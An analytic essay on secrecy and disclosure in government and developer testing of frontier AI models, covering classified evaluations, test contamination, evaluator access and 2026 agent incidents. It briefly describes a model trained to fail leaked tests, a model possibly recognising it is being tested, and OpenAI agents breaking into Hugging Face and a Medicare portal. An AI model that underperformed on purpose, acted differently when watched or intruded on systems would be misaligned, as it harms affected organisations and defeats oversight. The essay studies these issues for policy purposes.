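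The classifier made false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. During events in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that a second step, in which a system reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not give detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic, which would have been more informative than the results on artificial prompts.

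Overall, the case supports cleared testing. Anthropic probably could not have written the indicator list alone, and the NNSA turned secret expertise into a tool that people without top secret clearances could build and check. The case also shows that a developer can publish quite detailed results, since the public learned who took part, when they started, which models they tested, how they designed the classifier and how well it did on artificial prompts.

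But the published scores measure the classifier, not Claude. The public still does not know how much either version of Claude could have helped a weapons builder, or how much help the NNSA would have considered too much. The need for secret knowledge explains why the NNSA kept its questions secret, but not obviously why nobody published even a one-line verdict on the model.

### Published tasks stop measuring anything

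Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. If testers post their questions and answers online, copies can end up in the next model's training data even when nobody intends it, a problem researchers call contamination. The model may then repeat an answer it has seen, and its score no longer shows whether it could have worked the answer out.

A simple model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that a model can really solve a share $a$ of the tasks, and that it has memorized the answers to a share $c$ of them, spread evenly across easy and hard ones. Its observed score is then

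$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

If a model's true ability is 40% and it has memorized 30% of the tasks, it scores 58%. With a threshold of 50%, the agency would treat the model as dangerous even though its true ability is below the threshold. The agency could correct the score if it knew the memorized share $c$, but it usually does not. If $c$ could be anywhere from zero to 30%, a score of 58% is compatible with any true ability from 40% to 58%, and running the same tasks again will not narrow that range.

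Accidental contamination of a test for dangerous abilities usually leads to excess caution, because memorized answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. One drawback is that a developer can then dismiss any alarming score as memorization. Deliberate contamination is worse, because a developer that has the tasks could train its model to fail them without reducing its wider abilities. If 30% of the tasks leaked, a model that can solve 70% of the tasks but was trained to fail the leaked ones would score 49%, below the 50% threshold.

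Keeping answers out of training data is a persuasive reason to keep tasks private, even in tests with nothing dangerous in them. Testers can do that by storing the questions on a private server without involving any official, so it is not a reason to classify anything. Once testers retire a task, they no longer need to keep it private and can publish it as an example of what they were measuring. The reason does not cover scores or thresholds, because publishing those does not put any answers into training data.

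One argument for classified testing is that a developer can see the questions testers send to a model running on its computers. Running the model inside a government network, as the NNSA did with Claude, prevents this. But the developer then has to hand over the model, or at least a working copy, and most would do so only on strict terms.

### Developers share unreleased models only in confidence

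A voluntary system gives the government only what companies choose to share, and a useful test requires them to share something extremely sensitive, such as an unreleased model with weakened safeguards. Anyone who stole that model would have a powerful hacking tool that rarely refuses a request. A competitor who learned its test scores would know what to expect and roughly when. The White House order makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and its terms for early access cover confidentiality and insider risk.

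Supporters of secrecy can therefore argue that confidentiality is what gets the government in the door. CSET noted that companies may resist disclosing advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and may hesitate to report harmful incidents for fear of their reputations. If an agency published one embarrassing score, the next company might stay away, and then neither the public nor the government would learn anything. ONCD made a similar claim about customers. It withheld 28 records that identify the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a covered model, on the grounds that their names came from confidential customer lists that had been submitted for national security purposes. (A list of organizations with early access to a strong hacking model would also be a handy list of targets for anyone who wanted to steal it, although Bot Mutiny's summary of the letter does not include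 that reason.)

This argument is convincing until a model is released, but much less so afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the US government after the 2024 reports on their models, and Altman announced the 2026 review himself. They are only two companies, and a score that shows serious hacking ability might bother them more than the 2024 reports did. Still, their behavior suggests that the large developers can tolerate some publication after launch.

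Commercial confidentiality also does not justify keeping secret the rules that the government wrote itself. ONCD seems to have accepted this, since it did not claim the exemption for commercial information when it withheld the framework document.

### Early knowledge as a national advantage

Some supporters think the government should keep results private because knowing them first is valuable. A commentary in Semafor argued that the real use of the guidelines is to give the US government "a head start on what's coming", which could help with both offensive and defensive cyber operations. If the NSA learns weeks before anyone else that a model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, it can find that flaw in government systems and get it repaired, and it could also use the flaw against a foreign target. If the score were published, everyone else would know to look for the flaw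 too.

This fits the administration's account of the order's purpose. The White House described it as a way for companies to share models "in order to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own cyber defenses", according to PBS, and denied that it was conducting oversight of all new models. On that view, the reviews are a form of intelligence gathering, and the public has no more claim to the results than to other intelligence. The Semafor commentary argued that AI testing was still too immature to certify any model as safe, so the government was not hiding a reliable verdict. It conceded that secret testing does not inspire confidence and that nobody approves drugs or tests car safety this way.

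That reply somewhat weakens the case for secrecy, since results too crude to reassure the public are probably also an unreliable basis for an intelligence advantage. A head start can justify withholding scores, decisions and even the fact of a test, but for most models it should not last long. The framework allows up to 30 days before trusted partners get access, and once a model is on sale, foreign governments can test it themselves. The head start lasts longer for a model its developer never releases widely. Offense and defense also conflict, because an agency that wants to exploit a flaw has to leave it unrepaired.

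CSET wrote that the government may wish to pursue strategic ambiguity. But it added that there are strong reasons to disclose even fairly sensitive information, partly because too much secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries.

### The case for more secrecy at the laboratories

Other writers think the debate about publishing test results misses the bigger problem, which is theft. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that AI companies working toward human-level systems are more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories than like drug companies. Arnold is a political scientist who has written books about the harms of excessive government secrecy, so he does not defend secrecy by default. He worries that China could steal or sabotage the most advanced American models. He cited a 2025 report by Gladstone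 AI, a consultancy, that described attacks costing under $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, and a technique for working out a small model's design from the power consumption of the hardware running it.

Arnold proposed three tiers:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with minimal public disclosure.
- Intermediate-risk models would face mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy over the most sensitive assets, such as model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and new algorithms.
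- High-risk models would come under something like military rules, with government-audited data centers, federal clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

To support the nuclear precedent, Mark and Scher cite the fact that nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicized reports of a non-state group having one, though they allow that secrecy's contribution "may be indirect". They also acknowledge that the basic science was public before the war and that building a bomb took infrastructure on a scale few could afford. If frontier AI keeps needing huge numbers of chips, the difficulty of getting them may hold rivals back more than secrecy does.

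Arnold's argument is strongest for model weights, which are not one of the seven parts of an evaluation, and a spy who has the weights does not need the test report. For intermediate models, his proposal calls for more disclosure of safety evaluations than the administration now offers. He did not specify what should happen to test results for high-risk models, but if the model were a state secret, derivative classification would cover much of any report on it. The public would then probably know least about the most dangerous models, unless the classification guide made an exception for scores and decisions.

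## The case for publishing the rules and results and protecting only dangerous details

On September 9, 2026, 28 organizations asked President Trump to publish the AI testing framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The other signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative-leaning group, to Public Citizen, a consumer group. All 28 groups accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but they wanted it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

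Other critics draw the line in roughly the same place, but for different reasons, and those reasons don't all justify publishing the same things.

### Outsiders cannot judge the evaluators

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a developer's claim that its model is safe enough to release. That opinion is useful to outsiders only if they have some reason to trust the evaluators. Under the current arrangement, outsiders don't know who the evaluators are, whether their assumptions are sound or whether they are competent, and independent scholars have no way to find out.

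Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, added that the public cannot scrutinize the "quality or the relevance" of the benchmarks. Even a well-made test can measure the wrong thing. The classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model could appear harmless on it and still be very good at biology. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that rules can restrain companies only if people outside those companies know the rules.

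None of this is evidence that the evaluators are bad. The NSA probably knows more about breaking into networks than any university does. But evaluating a language model also requires getting the best performance out of it and doing statistics on a handful of runs, and outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has those skills.

### Hidden criteria invite suspicion of favoritism

Cato also warned that people will suspect a company of winning approval through cronyism or political standing. Restricting a model raises similar suspicions. In June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). This is almost certainly the suspension that the Congressional Research Service described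 without naming a model. It lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had found a serious danger or were punishing a company they disliked.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that also signed the September letter, made the argument more harshly. It called the arrangement the functional equivalent of a licensing regime and thought it especially dangerous because of what it described as Trump's history of corruption and retaliation.

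Both think tanks complain that even an honest agency could not clear itself of favoritism, so neither needs to show that officials actually favored anyone. De Mooy noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also went through a two-week restricted rollout, which is some evidence against a simple vendetta.

Choosing "trusted partners" can lead to a more ordinary kind of favoritism. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that early access to the strongest models is a commercial advantage, so officials who choose the partners are partly choosing which firms win. Without published criteria, existing relationships may matter more than need. Liu cites as a precedent the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 to work with industry. The collaborative never published clear membership rules, and its first members were mostly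 large vendors such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to clarify who could join and how. De Mooy put the number of organizations with early access to frontier models at roughly 100 in August 2026, and the criteria for choosing them were also unpublished.

### Smaller developers cannot plan

The September signatories argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, gave the same account. But Forlini's sources said that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August 4 briefing.

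De Mooy thought that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review that model. This matters most to developers that plan to publish their models' weights, because they cannot recall the weights if officials object later. Predictability also matters to customers. Universities, health systems and banks that had built on Anthropic's models learned in June that a government decision could cut off a supplier without warning.

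Secrecy may also undermine the framework, since companies that know too little about it may not opt in. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under President Biden.

This complaint alone doesn't require publication. Officials could brief any developer that asks, under a nondisclosure agreement, and the public would be no better informed.

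### Nobody outside can correct a mistake

The Federation of American Scientists' memo is mainly about errors. Since the NSA Director both helps to set the benchmark and applies it, no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The director could designate a harmless model, which costs its developer time and the government money, or could miss a dangerous one, which then goes on sale without extra safeguards. Developers cannot check that officials treat every company the same way, so some may decide that taking part is not worth it. (How often secrecy has really hidden errors is a historical question, and nuclear weapons have the longest record.)

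Liu proposes that the Defense Department hire independent assessors from the Federally Funded Research and Development Centers. These are nonprofit institutes, such as Lincoln Laboratory at MIT, that work under long-term government contracts and already have cleared staff and secure buildings. The centers would run the tests, and the NSA Director would still make the final decision. Liu estimated that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year, for perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations a year.

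For each standard, the assessors would report "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or "undetermined". The third option makes a big difference. In the hypothetical ten-run test, suppose that the danger line is a true success rate of 70% and that the assessors give a firm answer only when the whole 95% interval lies on one side of it. Three successes or fewer would count as "does not exceed". Anything from four to ten would be "undetermined", because even a perfect score leaves a lowest compatible rate of

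$$0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

The model that "passed" with six successes would therefore be undetermined, and the next step would be to run more tests. With a hundred runs, 60 or fewer successes would give a firm "does not exceed", and 80 or more would give a firm "exceeds".

The plan's weakness is that the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, would fund the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists memo concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated". The assessors' reports would also stay classified, so the plan could fix many errors inside the government but would not inform the public. It should count as a disclosure proposal only where it deals with trusted partners.

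### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute raise a more basic objection than missing documents, drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated estimating a risk, which experts can do, from deciding how much of it to accept, which depends on what the public values. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people normally accept.

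Starr also distinguished individual risk, the yearly chance that any one person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. He thought democracies weigh both, while autocracies and military organizations put too much weight on societal risk to protect the regime. He considered it a mark of an autocratic society when technical experts move from estimating risks to deciding on them.

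Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this has happened with AI. They say AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over deciding how much risk is acceptable, and have used the idea of a race with China to justify lower safety standards, especially for military systems. These lower standards then spread because military engineering rules influence civilian ones.

Their subject is military use of AI, and they mostly blame technologists, so their argument only partly applies to classified tests of commercial models. The part that applies is that a threshold is a value judgment. When the NSA Director decides how much hacking ability is too much, the choice reflects how he weighs American innovation against the safety of hospitals and banks, and secrecy keeps everyone else out of that decision. It is less clear that a secret threshold will be too lax. Designation gives the government early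 access to a model, so an intelligence agency might well prefer a strict threshold that captures more models. The argument supports a public debate about where to set the threshold, which people can have in ordinary language without seeing the test tasks.

### What the critics would publish

Cato would publish the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art" and the criteria that evaluators use, and withhold only details that could help someone carry out an attack. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public also has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

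De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, has the most detailed list. Her proposals include:

- unclassified statements of which kinds of ability trigger a review, what evidence the government needs and how the NSA Director decides;
- a fixed set of five outcomes (proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay, or restriction under a named legal power), each with written reasons;
- yearly statistics on the number of models reviewed, how long reviews took and how they ended;
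- prompt public notice, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction.

De Mooy's precedent is export control. For decades the government has published numerical limits, such as key lengths for encryption, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods secret. The equivalent for AI has usually been a threshold for the computation used in training, set at $10^{26}$ operations in several American proposals and $10^{25}$ in the European Union's AI Act. She points out that this measures a model's cost more than its danger. A developer can stay just under the threshold, or improve a finished model with extra training that adds little to the total. She would use the public threshold only as a first screen, followed by secret tests.

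The Federation of American Scientists would have NIST take public comment and then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Each candidate would have to show a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to guard the model, a public benefit in proportion to its commercial gain, and a willingness to log its use of the model. A business relationship with the developer could not be the basis for selection.

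Some senators have asked for a similar split. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) in August, they asked the administration to reply with an unclassified explanation of its standards for restricting models, "with a classified annex if necessary". The executive order on classification already recommends this format for documents in general.

### A reporting standard for dangerous tests

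These proposals leave open how much detail a published result should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful answer so far. It is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. People from organizations including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and METR, which tests frontier models, wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

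STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, elicitation, the model's results, a comparison with humans, and the testers' overall interpretation. Readers give each criterion one point, half a point or zero. Several criteria address gaps that the ten-run example exposed. Testers have to report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, what scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. They should also report how long they had to interpret results before release and whether they disagreed.

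McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text for each criterion. In one sample, the testers registered in advance that a score under 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, while a higher score would call for more tests. Another sample shows how to publish a dangerous question, which asks for a protocol for enhancing a pathogen. They include what a full answer must contain and the question's difficulty, which is at the 54th percentile, but black out the pathogen, the genes and about 600 words of protocol.

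If even a redacted version would be too risky, the developer can omit the detail without losing points if it gives the information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

STREAM is therefore good evidence that a report can be informative without revealing dangerous details. However, McCaslin and colleagues designed it for question-and-answer benchmarks, not for red-teaming or experiments with human volunteers. It also grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test would get top marks if it were described in full. The American situation raises another problem. Under STREAM, a company runs the test and a government institute can vouch for the missing details, but when the government runs the test, someone else has to vouch for them.

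The table applies the proposals to the seven parts of an evaluation.

| Part | What the proposals would publish | What they would keep secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test tasks | Number of tasks and a redacted example (McCaslin and colleagues) | All other tasks and the answers |
| Elicitation method | Model version, active safeguards, techniques used (McCaslin and colleagues) | Sensitive details, if an independent body has seen them |
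| Score | Results with uncertainty (McCaslin and colleagues) | The whole technical report (Federation of American Scientists) |
| Threshold | Criteria in words (Cato Institute, De Mooy); score ranges (McCaslin and colleagues) | The benchmark behind it |
| Decision | One of five outcomes, with reasons (De Mooy) | Narrow redactions for national security |
| Who took part | Criteria for partners (Federation of American Scientists) | Possibly the partners' names |
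| Fact of the test | Yearly counts, and notice of any restriction (De Mooy) | Possibly reviews of unreleased models |

The critics disagree most about whether to publish scores. The Federation of American Scientists would keep the assessors' reports classified, but STREAM assumes the developer publishes results by default.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Disclosure would be easier if neither developers nor evaluators had to hand over their secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define a "mutual privacy problem" as one in which each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator needs access to the model, and the developer wants some assurance about how the evaluator uses it, which can expose the evaluator's questions.

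In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested a solution with UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial relied on a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot look into (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*).

1. Anthropic supplied a model, and UK AISI supplied a set of biology questions with answers.
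2. UK AISI also supplied the code that would put the questions to the model. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions.
3. Both sides approved the code. Either of them could have refused.
4. The model and the questions went into the enclave, where UK AISI could not copy the model's weights and Anthropic could not read the questions.
5. The enclave ran the test in under two hours and produced certificates showing that it had run only the approved code.

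None of the material was secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download, and the questions came from a public dataset called CAMEL Biology. The trial showed that the procedure works and that a government body and an AI company can agree on it. It did not show how a frontier model would perform, and it did not test the security with material whose leak would have mattered.

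Beers and Toner thought that the research problems were solved but that the largest models would need "significant engineering work". Bucknall and colleagues were more cautious, noting that the trial covered only benchmarking and that UK AISI could see the model's architecture (its internal structure), which most developers guard closely. Elicitation is also difficult because testers normally try a prompt, look at the answer and adjust, which fits poorly with code that both sides have approved in advance. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to develop these methods further, as Collins (2026) reported in *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

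An enclave protects the two parties from each other, and the public learns only what they choose to release. An agency could still help outsiders by publishing the enclave's certificate alongside a score. The certificate would show that the approved test produced the score, but not that the test was any good.

### Public facts can add up to a secret

Defenders of secrecy can reply that harmless facts stop being harmless once somebody combines them. Averages are a good example. Suppose that an agency publishes the average score of all the models it has tested and how many it has designated. After four models the average is 5.0 successes out of ten, with none designated. After the fifth, it is 5.6, with one designated. Anyone can work out the fifth model's score:

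$$5 \times 5.6 - 4 \times 5.0 = 8$$

If the developer has announced its review, as Altman did for Astra, everyone knows whose score it is. They can also work out that the threshold is six, seven or eight, because at least one of the first four models must have scored five or more without being designated, and a score of eight was enough for designation.

The objection rules out publishing running averages, but it barely applies to De Mooy's yearly counts, which contain no scores. A count such as "twelve reviewed, two designated" leaks almost nothing, but it also gives readers almost no way to judge whether the twelve decisions were right.

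Decisions about named models are harder to publish safely. A reader could compare them with public benchmarks, notice that officials designate every model above a certain score, and get a rough idea of the threshold. That would do some harm, but only a little if a rival gains as little from knowing a threshold as the earlier comparison suggested. The agency could also wait to publish a decision until the model is on sale.

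The reply is too broad to serve as a general reason for secrecy, because any fact could turn out to be the missing piece. Officials who use it should be able to name the inference they fear, as the classification order already expects them to describe the damage.

Publishing criteria also lets developers design their systems to meet them. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs to recognize an official emissions test and change how they ran. This is a good reason to hide the details of a test, but a poor reason to hide the kind of ability being tested. Volkswagen's customers knew that the government was measuring emissions, and regulators could not have run the program in secret.

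### A summary can mislead

A second reply is that a partial account may be worse than none. The agency that ran the test would write the summary and would have a strong incentive to leave out the embarrassing parts. McCaslin and colleagues give corporate examples, including Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The White House's bare assurance about cryptography in December 2026 is a small example of the problem.

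The reply is right about free-form summaries, but it is weaker against summaries whose form the agency fixes beforehand. An agency that must choose between "exceeds", "does not exceed" and "undetermined", and must publish the number of runs, has far less room to make six out of ten sound safe.

The agency could also prove that it set the threshold before the test, without revealing what the threshold is. It would publish a short code beforehand, calculated from the threshold and a long random number. The code doesn't reveal the threshold, but a cleared inspector who later sees both numbers can recalculate the code and check that it matches the published one. This costs almost nothing, and it would settle the suspicion that officials changed the threshold after they saw the score.

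An independent attestation would do more, if someone suitable can give it. An attestation from a research center that depends on the Defense Department is better than none. An inspector general or a foreign institute would be more convincing, although officials might not share the most sensitive material with either.

### Which proposals hold up

The case for publishing is strongest for the rules. The definitions, the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the time limits and the criteria for trusted partners describe the government's procedure and reveal nothing about any particular model. Developers will to some extent design their models to meet the published rules, but keeping the test itself classified limits the damage. It is hard to see a good security reason for withholding the rules.

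Publishing named decisions with short reasons also remains a sound remedy once a model is on sale, and it is the only one on the list that directly addresses favoritism. If officials had published even a paragraph about the June restriction on Anthropic, outsiders could have compared it with the treatment of GPT-5.6.

The case for publishing scores is less clear. For cyber tests, a three-way verdict with the number of runs seems worth publishing after release. For nuclear, chemical and biological tests, where a high score could confirm that a model's dangerous answers are correct, the result should probably go to an independent body, with only that body's statement made public. Redacted examples are safer to publish for biology than for cyber tasks built on an unpatched flaw, because a hint about the affected software might be enough for someone to find the flaw.

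## The case that company secrecy hides more than classification does

If the White House published the testing framework and the NSA released every benchmark score, readers would learn how well certain models can hack and which ones officials had designated. They would still know very little about the models that companies use internally and have not announced, the tests that developers run on them, or what goes wrong during training. Some writers conclude that developers hold most of the information about frontier risk that the public lacks. If they are right, declassifying government tests would add little to public knowledge.

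### Models that only the company uses

A developer usually finishes training a model weeks or months before anyone outside can use it, because engineers still have to teach it to refuse harmful requests and make it cheaper to run. Meanwhile the company's own staff use it, including for research on the next model. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's AI policy, estimates that these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. The estimate is probably rough, since outsiders can't see the undisclosed models.

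A company can have a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney pointed to another OpenAI model, which reached gold-medal standard on a prestigious mathematics competition in 2025 and was still months from release. They called the dangers of such models "invisible to the public, policymakers, and third-party auditors." In both cases the public at least knew the model existed, because OpenAI had chosen to mention it.

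Executive Order 14409 covers little of this period. Its early-access window is meant for models that developers plan to release. Developers can also ask about a model still under development, but the America First Policy Institute found it unclear whether this involves government access or testing, and at what stage.

Suppose a company's staff use a model for two months before its release, and the company gives the government the full 30 days at the end of that period to test it. Staff will have used the model for about a month before testing starts. If the company never releases the model, the testers may never see it. According to the institute, the government has no view into Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model.

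Even the June export controls on Anthropic applied only to the two models they named. The institute cited reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and faced no controls. If the reports are right, employees whom the order barred from using Mythos 5 could have used a stronger model.

### What outside evaluators get to see

The main public account of a new model's dangers is usually its system card, in which the developer reports its own tests. The developer chooses what to test, how much effort to put into the tests, and what to publish. Developers also invite outside evaluators to test some models before release, but how well these evaluators can check a system card depends on what the developer lets them do.

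*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides evaluators' access into three parts: how much of the model they can reach, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Charnock and colleagues surveyed existing standards, the research literature, and evaluation reports published by companies and evaluators, and used expert discussions to help sort the kinds of access into levels.

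Time is the easiest part of evaluators' access to measure. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Elsewhere they report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.) With three weeks or less, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually lack time to design new ones, adapt old ones or rerun a test that broke, so they mostly find obvious problems.

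Most evaluators also have only "black-box" access, which lets them send the model prompts and read its replies, and sometimes its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers and train it further on their own data, while "white-box" access is full access to the model.

A made-up case shows why this matters. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 replies to a certain kind of request, and that testers can send the request 500 times. The chance that they never see the dangerous reply is

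$$(1-0.001)^{500} \approx 0.61$$

If a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts on average, testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If the public later makes the same request a million times, the model will give the dangerous help about a thousand times. Grey-box access can include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which would let testers estimate a rare behavior from far fewer attempts. That access also lets testers work out some of the model's design, which is one reason companies are reluctant to grant it.

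The limit of 500 attempts is plausible. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, testers described sharing a single access point with other testing groups and quickly hitting its usage cap. Some also reported getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. Charnock and colleagues had seen some improvement in the time evaluators got, so either conditions worsened during the year or the two accounts cover different companies.

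Evaluators also often receive little information with the model. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Charnock and colleagues treat this kind of yes-or-no statement as the least informative level of disclosure about internal tests. The next level includes sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the highest includes full reports with thresholds and transcripts. An attestation has some value, because a company would take a real risk by lying in one, but METR could not learn from it what OpenAI had tested or how thoroughly.

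Without that detail, evaluators can miss an important kind of selective reporting. A developer might publish only the scores a model gets with its safeguards on, which would look reassuring but give a poor idea of what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues worked mainly from published reports, so they would have missed generous access arrangements that nobody wrote about. They give examples of short or narrow access but don't count how often either occurs. They also concede that longer access takes up company staff time, and that a model can change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators end up having tested the wrong version.

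### Who sets the terms

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about contracts in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Developers usually give outsiders non-public information under private agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, its scope and whether anyone publishes the result. The paper reviewed current AI assessments and auditing in other industries. Several of its contributors work for organizations that test or audit AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing but also firsthand knowledge of the practice.

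Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not get access to the next model. This risk can influence evaluators even if no company makes a threat, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has.

There is some evidence against this view. Anthropic reported a concern from Apollo Research that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested. So evaluators do sometimes get unwelcome findings into public documents, although readers can't see the findings that were left out.

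Brundage and colleagues would give auditors deep access to secret material and have them publish their conclusions. They do not want companies to publish everything, because many details are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. To show how much trust a conclusion deserves, they define four "assurance levels". The first matches the best current practice, and the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons, so no audit available today can rule out such deception.

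### Two incidents and when the public learned of them

The disputes so far are about planned tests, but companies also hold the records of unplanned events, as two incidents involving OpenAI's agents showed in 2026. An agent is a model that takes actions by itself, such as browsing websites or running programs. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

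| | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | July 11 to 13 | June 19, Australian time |
| OpenAI identified its own agents | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Affected organization knew | By July 16 | Email sent September 10, read September 11 |
| Public knew | July 16 for the breach, late July for OpenAI's role | September 24 |
| Detailed account from outside OpenAI | August 26 | November 23 |

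Hugging Face announced its own breach within days, before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part in late July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own. METR gave rough counts of the agents involved and the messages they exchanged. It almost certainly needed OpenAI's records for that, so the most informative outside account of the year depended on the developer's help.

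The Australian case went much more slowly. OpenAI found the activity during a review of earlier agent runs, begun after the Hugging Face breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Its security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, but OpenAI didn't email the Australian agency that runs Medicare until four weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. The company conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

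The government was responsible for part of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the agency found the message about 36 hours later during a daily check. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on September 19, nine days after the email. The public learned of it when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported his statement on the morning of September 24 in Australia.

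Most of these dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reviewed them. In one text, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to make anything about the breach public without "mutual agreement". He may have wanted time to secure the portal before strangers started looking at it, which would be a good reason. Still, the text shows how easily a government and a company could agree to withhold information without classifying anything.

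The harm in Australia was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and ministers described the impact as minor. A minor incident probably deserves less urgency than a break-in at a company that much of the AI industry uses. But the difference between the two timelines also seems to come from who had the evidence. Hugging Face could see its own breach, while the Australian agency seems not to have known about its breach until OpenAI wrote to it, so for at least four weeks OpenAI alone decided when anyone would find out.

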